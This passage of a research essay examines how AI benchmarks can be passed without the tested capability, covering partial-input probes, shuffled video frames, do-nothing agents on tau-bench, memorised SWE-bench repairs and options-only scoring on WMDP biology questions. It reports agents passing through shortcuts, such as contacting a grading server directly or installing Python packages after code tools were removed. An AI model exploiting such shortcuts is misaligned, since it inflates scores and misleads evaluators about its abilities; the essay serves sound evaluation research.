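A model that cannot follow order could still score above 6.3%. It might guess "speeding up" or "slowing down" once for each video, perhaps because of some irrelevant difference between the recordings, and then answer both questions about that video consistently. It would then need only two lucky guesses to pass, which would happen 25% of the time. A score of 15% or 20% is therefore weaker evidence that a model follows events than the 6.3% baseline suggests.

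Li, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the full videos, sampled at one frame per second, and with three reduced inputs (all figures are percentages):

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers right | One question right for both videos | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Question only | 47.3 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
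| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Independent guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

With the reduced inputs, GPT-5's single answers were about as accurate as coin tosses, but its paired scores were near zero because it usually gave the same answer for both videos, which pair scoring penalises. These scores are strong evidence that GPT-5 had no working shortcut on TimeBlind. A model trained on similar pairs might still find one, because people filmed more than half of the videos, and two takes of the same scene can differ in small ways that the reviewers missed.

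GPT-5's score of 46.3% with the frames in order probably understates its ability. At one frame per second, a model may not receive the frames that distinguish shaking a cup from holding it still. Sampling five frames per second raised GPT-5's score to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 48.2% to 56.2%. People got all four answers right 98.2% of the time, so the questions are clear.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DyBench, a benchmark of 1,507 video pairs. The second video in each pair is the first one played backwards, mirrored or with two segments swapped. Both videos come with the same question, and a model must answer correctly for both. Guessing succeeds on 13.3% of pairs. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 71.7% with the full videos, 6.8% with a single frame, 7.7% with shuffled frames and 6.1% with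 no video. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.9% with the full videos to about 5% or less in the other three conditions.

Mirroring is the weakest of the three alterations. A car that drives left usually faces left, and in the mirrored video it faces right, so a single frame could reveal the correct direction in both videos. Single-frame scores were low over the whole benchmark, but these overall scores do not show whether the mirrored pairs were harder or easier than the rest.

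Altered footage can also cause failures that have little to do with order. GPT-5.1 answered 76.7% of questions correctly on the original videos and 63.7% overall, which implies about 51% on the altered ones. It may have relied on how events usually go, as GPT-4o did with the campfire, or it may have made errors because reversed or spliced footage looks unnatural. A designer who alters an agent task so that the right answer changes has to rule out the same two explanations.

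TempCompass, the set of short clips that Rahman used, was an earlier attempt at matching. Its makers reversed some videos and changed the speed of others. But Du and colleagues report plain accuracy for it, so a model that gives the same answer to both videos in a two-option pair gets half credit. Pairing prevents a fixed guess from earning credit only if the scoring requires both answers to be correct.

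### Labelling each question by what it needs

A designer can measure what information each question needs instead of trying to make every question depend on order. Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *DementiaCare-Bench* for 2,023 questions about caregiver-training videos. They gave GPT-4o each question with no frames, with one frame, with shuffled frames and with the frames in order. GPT-4o answered five times under each condition, with the answer options rearranged, and passed only if it was right all five times. The researchers labelled each question with the least information GPT-4o needed to pass, and discarded questions it failed under all four conditions.

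The designers had written 77.7% of the questions to require ordered frames, but by this measure only 34.8% did. Almost half needed no video, although the designers had intended this for only 12.4%, as a control. They attribute the gap to writing the questions from a text record of each clip, since such questions can often be answered from text.

Even 34.8% is probably too high, because a model that picks the right answer from the text four times out of five will get five in a row only about a third of the time. When it misses one, the question fails the text condition and may be labeled as needing more than text. On a subset of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 55.3% of the supposedly order-dependent questions correctly with no frames and 72.7% with 32 frames. GPT-4o later answered only 61.8% of the order-dependent questions correctly, although it had answered each one correctly five times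 with ordered frames when the labels were assigned. The labels are useful for comparing large groups of questions, but an individual question's label may change on a second run.

The benchmark also contains natural matched pairs. Thirty-eight of the 56 source videos show the same incident twice, first with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and then with the one that experts recommend. When asked whether the response was appropriate, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50% without the video, which is what the pairing should produce. This supports the view that the wording of these questions does not reveal the answer. Sheikholeslami and colleagues conclude that the model cannot recognise good care when shown it, but a test without the video cannot establish that. By contrast, the same model scored 100% without the video on questions about safe care in general.

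### What the rebuilt tests left out

All of these designs narrowed what the test covers. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues kept 50 of 574 classes, and Diving48 covers one sport. A model that can tell 48 types of dive apart may still be poor at following a conversation or a football match. In Messick's terms, the designers reduced construct-irrelevant easiness but increased construct underrepresentation.

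The videos are also short, averaging four seconds in Something-Something and eight and a half in TimeBlind, so neither dataset tests whether a model can connect events that are minutes apart. TimeBlind's two-option questions make pair scoring simple, but they never require a model to describe an event in its own words.

Researchers usually controlled what the videos showed by staging them. Something-Something's contributors acted out labels, and some of DyBench's videos show processes running backwards. DementiaCare-Bench uses well-lit training films in which actors play the people with dementia, and their behaviour is easier to read than it would be in a real home. Sheikholeslami and colleagues accept that a good score on the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for use with real caregivers.

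TimeBlind's reviewers also spent 62.2 hours checking the pairs, or about six minutes for each of the 600 sets they kept. That is manageable for eight-second videos and yes-or-no questions. Checking would be much harder for an agent task that takes a skilled person a day, because a reviewer would have to look for unintended differences in every file and server the agent can reach.

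## Measuring how far a test can be solved without the capability

Along with Diving48, Li, Li and Vasconcelos proposed a way to measure the flaw that they built it to avoid. They start from representations. A representation describes one property of a video, such as which objects appear in it or how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. For a dataset D and a representation φ, they define

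M(D, φ) = the best score that any algorithm can reach on D using only φ.

They call a dataset well calibrated if the representation that the task really needs, φ_g, scores higher than every other:

M(D, φ) < M(D, φ_g) for every φ other than φ_g.

Researchers often assume that the method with the highest score has captured the task. On a well-calibrated dataset, they will be right once they have tried enough methods. However, calibration only requires agents with the capability to score higher than agents without it, by any margin. If agents without the capability can pass 80% of the tasks and agents with it pass 81%, the dataset is well calibrated, but a pass is almost no evidence of the capability. The threshold ε is stricter because it limits how often agents without the capability may pass, regardless of how well the others do.

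The representation bias of D towards φ compares the best score with M_rnd, the score from guessing:

B(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rnd ).

The bias is zero when φ does no better than chance. For UCF101, Li, Li and Vasconcelos cite a network that labelled 85.1% of clips correctly from three still frames. Chance is about 0.99% with 101 classes, so the network's accuracy was about 86 times chance. The bias is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 4.45. Perfect accuracy would give 4.62.

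They compared datasets by fitting a simple classifier to the output of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Classes | Bias towards objects | Highest possible bias | Accuracy implied by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 72% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 3.87 | 9% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.62 | 75% |
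| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 5.99 | 23% |

KTH, an early dataset of six actions, has almost the same bias score as Diving48, although the object features labelled 72% of KTH's clips correctly and only 9% of Diving48's. Li, Li and Vasconcelos call Kinetics the most biased dataset, but its high score comes largely from its having 400 classes. Because the score is a logarithm, it is hard to interpret without the accuracy and the chance level beside it.

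The measured bias is also too low, because M(D, φ) is defined as the best score of any algorithm and nobody can try them all. For UCF101, the object classifier gave 4.33, but the three-frame network had already reached 4.45, also using only still pictures.

### Why a larger dataset has the same flaw

Li, Li and Vasconcelos use a coin example to explain the effect of more data. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ordinary coins land heads, but has only bent coins that land heads 30% of the time. After 100 tosses, the estimate will be near 30%, give or take about 5 points. After 10,000 tosses, it will be within about half a point of 30%. The extra tosses make the researcher more certain of a figure that is wrong for ordinary coins.

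If the number of piano clips in UCF101 doubled, pianos would still appear in only one class, so a model could identify that class from the piano alone. Likewise, an evaluator who adds a hundred hacking challenges with published walkthroughs gets a more precise estimate of an inflated pass rate. Evaluators can detect the problem by running different representations on the same dataset, including some that should fail.

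Li, Li and Vasconcelos say that it is usually impossible to name every family of representations that leaves out what the task needs. They tested one network each for objects, scenes and people, and claimed only that Diving48 had less of these three biases than earlier datasets.

### Guessing from half of the question

Language researchers ran the same kind of check on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a classifier that never saw the premise (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On six of ten datasets, it beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. On SNLI, one of the largest, it scored 69.0%,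 compared with 34.3% for that baseline.

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses were each shown a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. Their writing habits made some words appear mostly in contradictions and others mostly in implications. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such statistical accidents from background knowledge about the world, which a model might reasonably use to judge a sentence, but the classifier's score does not separate the two.

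Partial-input baselines like this one can also guide repairs. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019), a set of commonsense problems, introduced AFLite, an algorithm that deletes the items that are easiest to predict. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) connects AFLite to representation bias and describes its steps. A language model trained on a small part of the data turns every remaining item into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then each train on a random portion of these items and predict the answers to the rest. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions for that item that are correct. AFLite removes the highest-scoring items and repeats the process on what is left.

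On SNLI, the language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% before AFLite filtering and 62.6% after it. Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a random subset of the same size, and it scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the fall. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers use the whole item, including the premise, so the filter removes questions that are easy for legitimate reasons along with those that contain clues that give away the answer. Filtering an agent test by how often agents pass would also remove tasks that are easy for legitimate reasons.

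### Training on the test set

A model that fails a test without the picture might pass it after learning the test's habits. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure this for benchmarks of questions about images and videos. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
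3. Have it answer the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the unseen one.

Every question x gets a bias score s(x), the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, s(x) is based on how close the model came. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x). Brown and colleagues subtract the score of the same model before any training, known as its zero-shot score, to find out how much it learned from the other questions. With the small language model Qwen2-7B they found:

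| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout of filmed rooms, and its designers generated most of the questions from templates. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Its size questions are often predictable too, because objects such as dishwashers are nearly all the same size. An ordinary blind test would have missed much of this predictability, because the untrained model did about equally badly on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and in MMStar, a benchmark whose makers selected questions that need the image. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

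MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, shows the opposite pattern. Training raised the score by almost nothing when the researchers averaged probabilities, and by 5.4 points when they counted right answers. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar text-only figure, 51.2%. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the images mostly by using what they already know. In support of this explanation, larger language models did better on MMMU without the images but no better on VSI-Bench.

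A designer can remove a learnable pattern by varying the answers, but this does not remove a model's prior knowledge, such as its knowledge of medicine. That knowledge may include the test itself. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that mentioning a dataset's name raised models' accuracy on questions without images, which suggests that the models had seen the dataset, or something like it, in training. Comparing scores before and after training cannot separate general knowledge from remembered answers.

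### Whether pruning removed the right questions

Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using hand-written rules about which answers were predictable. This lowered the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had trained on similar questions, from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores, which is the part that depends on seeing, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4, so it had widened because of which questions were removed, not because the test was shorter.

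An automatic version, which ranked questions by s(x) within each type, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7. On MMMU, where the probe had learned little, pruning widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range produced by removing questions at random. However, two versions of the probe mostly selected different VSI-Bench questions for removal, so s(x) is weak evidence against any single question. The hand-written rules also changed the test's content by deleting 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

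Asadi and colleagues pruned more simply, by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on about 49% of such questions, so many deletions may have been due to luck. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The pruning kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had already answered wrongly without the image, so its low score is poor evidence that it cannot interpret the images. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting questions from answer statistics instead of the tested model's own mistakes.

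### A failed probe proves little

If a probe succeeds without the information that a test supposedly needs, the test has a shortcut, but a probe's failure does not show that the test has none. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical dataset in which each premise and each hypothesis has an added code letter. A with B means that the premise implies the hypothesis, A with F means a contradiction, and A with D means neither. The other letters follow the same scheme, so neither letter alone gives any information about the answer. A model that reads only one of the sentences does no better than chance, while a model that reads both can use the letters to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

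They found a milder case in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the questions that researchers would have labelled "hard" because the first model failed them. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added word was "camera". Children near cameras in SNLI tend to be smiling, so the word suggests that the hypothesis is false. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since a noun carries part of the premise's meaning, but seeing one noun is not the same as reading the premise.

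A probe's instructions can also make it underestimate how much of a test a model can solve without the capability. In the usual blind test, the model is told that the image is missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.1 the questions as if the images were there, and its accuracy was higher on all three benchmarks they compared. MMMU-Pro excludes MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, yet three newer models still answered 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without images.

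Every score from such a probe is therefore a lower bound:

score of the best probe tried ≤ M(D, φ) ≤ best score possible without the capability.

Apart from sampling error, a stronger probe or a new idea about where to look for shortcuts can only raise the lower bound on how much of the test can be solved without the capability. The bound measures what a solver could exploit, which may be more than any particular model does exploit. For example, the Stress-Test's probe learns from the correct answers to four-fifths of the test, which a model under evaluation normally doesn't have.

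### From fixed inputs to agents

Researchers first ran this kind of check on agents that moved around simulated buildings. In Embodied Question Answering, an agent starts somewhere in a house and has to find an object, such as a car, before reporting its colour. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) answered each question with the most common training answer to that question, or to its closest match. This was right 48.5% of the time, while the best agent that walked through the house was right 44.3% of the time when it started 50 steps from the object. All but six of the 933 test questions had appeared in training.

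*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) replies that the blindfolded method navigates no better than chance, and that other agents' better navigation makes their answers more credible. Scoring navigation separately exposes a solver that never moves. But an agent can walk to the car it is asked about and still give the usual answer without looking, so reaching the car doesn't show that the agent used what it saw to answer.

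Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed vision from an agent that follows written directions. In unfamiliar houses, the blind agent reached the target 22.1% of the time and the sighted one 19.6%. With a different training method, the blind agent scored 13.9% and the sighted one 21.8%. An evaluator who had run only the second comparison would have concluded that the task required vision. M(D, φ) is the best score under any method, and by that standard the blind agent, at 22.1%, did as well as the sighted one, at 21.8%.

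Agent tests usually have far fewer items. The Stress-Test had 5,130 questions to learn from on VSI-Bench, but on Cybench's 40 challenges it would train on 32 and test on 8. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that do construction companies' accounts, puts the uncertainty of an overall score at about 15 points either way with 40 tasks and 4 points with 569. Running each task more times reduces the randomness between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. If a probe passes none of 40 tasks, its shortcut could still work on up to about 7% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. With so few tasks, an evaluator has to propose specific shortcuts and try them rather than rely on a classifier to find them.

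The formula for bias also stops being useful when chance is close to zero. For a flag of 32 random hexadecimal digits, a script that copies 10% of the flags from the internet has a bias of about 86, and one that copies half of them has a bias of about 88. The pass rates, 10% and 50%, show the difference much more clearly.

Many agent tasks have no short answer to predict, because the agent has to produce a program or change a server. A classifier can still predict whether an agent will pass. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for coding tasks, using the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the code. But such a prediction measures difficulty, which doesn't show whether a task can be solved without the capability. A task can be predictably easy because its answer leaked or because the bug is simple.

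Some benchmarks ask a model to read the record of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. One of them, *Who&When Pro*, creates failures by inserting an error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation, and tested it only on tasks it had not trained on. The classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of the runs of another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

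GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of those errors. Xu and Gao tested whether models were relying on where the reasoning stopped by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps and leaving the error where it was. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9 points. Xu and Gao had also trained models on the benchmark's own labels. These had scored nearly 100% before the change and lost between 31 and 99 points after it. Every model could have used the shortcut, but it accounted for much of the trained models' scores and little of the others'.

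Labelling conventions can create shortcuts even when nobody inserts an error. In tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive mistake in only 11.1% of failures, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). When few failures have such a mistake, the labelled step is nearly always the one where the agent gave up, so a method that always picks the last step will nearly always be right.

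All these probes work on a fixed input, but an agent can look for more information. A classifier that read all 40 Cybench task descriptions could fail completely because the descriptions do not contain the flags, while an agent with internet access could still find walkthroughs online. To measure how often agents can pass without the capability, an evaluator has to run them in the test environment and vary their access to the network, files and tools.

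## Running agents with the key information or tool removed

A removal test for an agent works like the single-frame test for video. The evaluator takes away what the capability needs, leaves the rest of the task as it was, and counts how many tasks the agent still passes. What to take away depends on the claim:

| Capability claim | What to remove | What a pass would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use a computer through its screen | Screenshots and mouse, leaving a terminal for typed commands | The task needs scripting, not screen use |
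| The agent can research questions on live websites | Everything except a search query and one result | The search engine did most of the work |
| The agent can repair unfamiliar code | The code, leaving the bug report | The report gives the answer away, or the model remembers the project or the repair |
| The model knows hazardous biology | The question, leaving the answer options | The options give the answer away, or the model can tell which one is true |
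| The agent can plan a long job | Its notes and its record of earlier steps, leaving the current state of the work | Each step follows from what is in front of the agent |

As with the probes of fixed inputs, the pass rate is only a lower bound on the share of the test that agents can solve without the capability.

An evaluator can also use shuffling with agents, by handing an agent the parts of a long job in random order. If the agent does equally well by finishing each part as it arrives, the job did not require it to plan their order.

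### Agents that do nothing

The most complete removal test is to run a do-nothing agent, which has no tools, information or skill and submits an empty or fixed answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The cause is a group of requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. To refuse properly, an agent has to look up the booking and apply the airline's rules. But the grader checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that says nothing also passes. The GPT-4o agent may have earned most or very little of its 35% on these tasks, and we can't tell which from the overall score. It would help to score these tasks separately from the rest and to require the reply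 to name the rule behind the refusal.

Other benchmarks with impossible tasks have the same weakness. In WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the correct answer is sometimes "N/A", and the model that grades these tasks accepts an empty reply. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, about 8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to say so. An agent that called every task infeasible should therefore score about 8%.

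Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives its length as 43 items. Some items concern the task, such as isolating the agent from the answers, clearing out data left by earlier tasks, and writing an automatic solver to prove that the task is possible. Others concern the grader and the published results. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the grading in seven, and with the reporting in all ten. They gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, but a single unmet item can let an agent pass every task, so the total is a poor guide to how wrong the benchmark's scores are.

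Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the test of exploiting known vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and the agent could contact it directly because it was on the same network. When they blocked this direct connection, success rates fell by 10%. They had removed something that only the shortcut needed, so the fall measures score inflation, which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same tasks without it.

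### Computer use without the screen

Epoch AI's reviewers judged that about 15% of OSWorld's 361 tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30%, typed commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. One task, installing an extension in a code editor, takes a single command. Another is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short script can do once the agent knows which file is open. The grader checks only the machine's final state, so an agent can pass either by clicking or by using commands and scripts.

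One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample. They ran no agents without the screen, so the 15% is a prediction of what a removal test would find. Epoch AI also notes that models with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the screen. This fits the prediction, but the leaderboard entries may differ in other ways.

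An agent may still be able to use a tool that has been removed from its scaffold. Epoch AI describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4, run without code-execution tools, still installed Python packages for spreadsheets on the test machine. To test a claim about screen use, an evaluator would have to disable the terminal and Python on the machine itself. Testing the broader claim that an agent can use a computer doesn't require this, since a terminal is part of a computer.

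OSWorld would be a poor basis for a claim about long planning. Epoch AI cites an analysis showing that the median task can be done with six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 5% of tasks need more than 50. Hiding the record of earlier steps removes very little from such a short task. On a longer task, the evaluator would also have to delete any files where the agent had written down its plan.

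### Web research with one search

WebVoyager tests agents on tasks from 15 real websites, and by early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates near 90%. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could write a Google query and open one of the results to look for the answer, but could do nothing further on the website. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, which the researchers graded by hand.

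With 100 tasks, that figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. It probably also understates how much the shortcut can help, because the one link the agent opens may be the wrong one, just as some of Huang and colleagues' frozen clips used badly chosen frames.

Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. The search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks. It solved nearly 50% of the tasks that take a person up to five steps, 18% of those that take six to ten, and 3% of those that take more than ten. The short tasks are therefore about as easy to solve by search as WebVoyager's, and only the longer tasks give much evidence that an agent can navigate websites.

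The best full agent in Xue and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of the new tasks. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and grading as well as in how much search helps, so the drop from nearly 90% doesn't measure score inflation. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google Search, a restriction that works only if the agents follow it.

### Bug repair without the code

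In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, without showing them the code. They gave the models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time, and the weakest model 60%.

Some reports mention the file, and a model can often guess it from the usual layout of a project. Liang and colleagues therefore set aside reports containing file paths or import statements, and ran the same test on other sets of tasks. The averages in this table are calculated from the values in their chart (percentage of correct files):

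| Tasks | Average of ten models | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59 | 70 |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 57 | 63 |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 39 | 50 |
| Tasks from seven other popular projects | 37 | 47 |

Liang and colleagues infer that the models remember specific tasks and are also biased towards the twelve projects in SWE-bench. These averages support the first claim better than the second. Within the twelve projects, the models did much worse on newer tasks than on the original ones. Memory of particular bugs would explain this, but the newer bugs may also be harder to locate. The models did almost as well on the seven other projects as on the newer tasks from the twelve, which gives little sign of a bias. But those two sets of tasks may differ in age and difficulty, so familiarity with the twelve projects could still have helped.

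An agent that finds the right file still has to write the repair. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues showed the models the code just before each passage that the official repair had changed and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 12% to 32% of the tasks, depending on the model. The experiment covered only SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison set, and it is hard to know how many of the matches were short, predictable lines that a model could write without having seen them.

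OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because models could recall its tasks and solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5, which had the official solutions, questioned three models for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new code with the correct line numbers when given only a task's identifier. A second model checked the strongest cases for answers that GPT-5 might have leaked through its questions. The examples show that recall happens, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it adds to a score.

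OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests reject correct repairs. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. If an agent without inside knowledge could solve none of those 82, it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

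Some of these flaws accidentally create a removal test, because the task's tests require a detail that its description omits. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

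OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete repairs. Passes on tasks with missing requirements are more suspicious, and it would be worth checking whether the model recalled the solutions.

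### Estimating how much recall adds

Comparing a model's repair with the official one is an unreliable way to detect recall. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can work out a similar repair from the bug report, and that a model that remembers the official repair can write it differently. They instead judged what the model had probably seen in training by checking first whether it could complete distinctive snippets from the project, then whether the repair was still in the project's code at the end of the model's training period.

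When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that met both conditions, the ten best submissions lost more than 20% of their success rate on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems.

This method may select for harder tasks. In many of the remaining tasks, somebody later removed or rewrote the repair, and code that needs rewriting may be harder to repair in the first place. Difficulty could therefore account for some of the loss. It also fits the trend, because stronger models would lose less on harder tasks whether or not they had memorized anything.

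Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code but kept the bug and the tests the same. They replaced the project's names for files, functions and classes, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", and translated the agent's commands back before running them. They also reworded the bug report, reordered the functions within files and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did.

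Under the full disguise, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Changing the names had by far the largest effect of any single step, lowering pass rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering the functions, the step most like shuffling video frames, lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

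### A control for confusion

An agent may do worse when names are disguised because the strange names confuse it, just as C3D did worse on frozen clips partly because it had never seen any. Whenever an agent fails a removal test, the unfamiliar input may be part of the cause.

A control is to remove something irrelevant that is about as noticeable as the item being tested. If that item is a program's manual, the evaluator could instead remove the manual for a program that the task does not use. Suppose that an agent normally passes 60% of the tasks, 50% without the irrelevant manual and 30% without the relevant one. The disturbance accounts for 10 of the 30 points lost, and the missing information for the other 20:

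effect of the information = P(pass | irrelevant item removed) − P(pass | needed item removed).

Another control is to apply the same change to tasks where it should not lower the pass rate. Chen and colleagues applied their disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model could not have memorised the repairs. Its pass rate was 17.27% both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise does not make the tasks harder to solve.

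The unchanged pass rate provides limited support because it represents only 19 passes. If the disguise had cut them by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have lost four or five, and random variation could have masked a loss of that size. The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified, mostly to navigate the code, but only 8% more on the new tasks. If unfamiliar names were confusing in themselves, the increases should have been similar.

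### Biology questions without the question

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to dangerous weapons. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorised the test because its reported training cutoff is before WMDP's release.

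Part of the shortcut needs no model. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported 42%. That paper also reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

All three models chose the right option in 405 cases without seeing the question. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such cases, and independent answers at the models' actual accuracy would have produced about 180, so the models must have been responding to the same features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

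They needed the set for an experiment on whether a model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if its developers filter the topic out of its training data. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter, then gave them complete questions (percentage correct):

| Training data | Robust questions | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2 | 73.3 |
| Strongly filtered | 34.7 | 49.1 |
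| Difference | 8.5 | 24.2 |

The filtered model still got almost half of the removed questions right, which suggests that they contain clues. But filtering made nearly three times as much difference on the removed questions as on the robust ones, so many of the removed questions also depend on biological knowledge. One is about the role of a viral enzyme, and the correct option describes copying the virus's genetic material. A model that knows some virology could recognise that description as true without seeing the question. Removing the 405 questions made the test harder to pass with test-taking tricks, but it also took out many questions that test biological knowledge.

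O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the other options instead of the question. The model saw only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare lengths or eliminate alternatives. About 200 questions do not work in this form. On the rest, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

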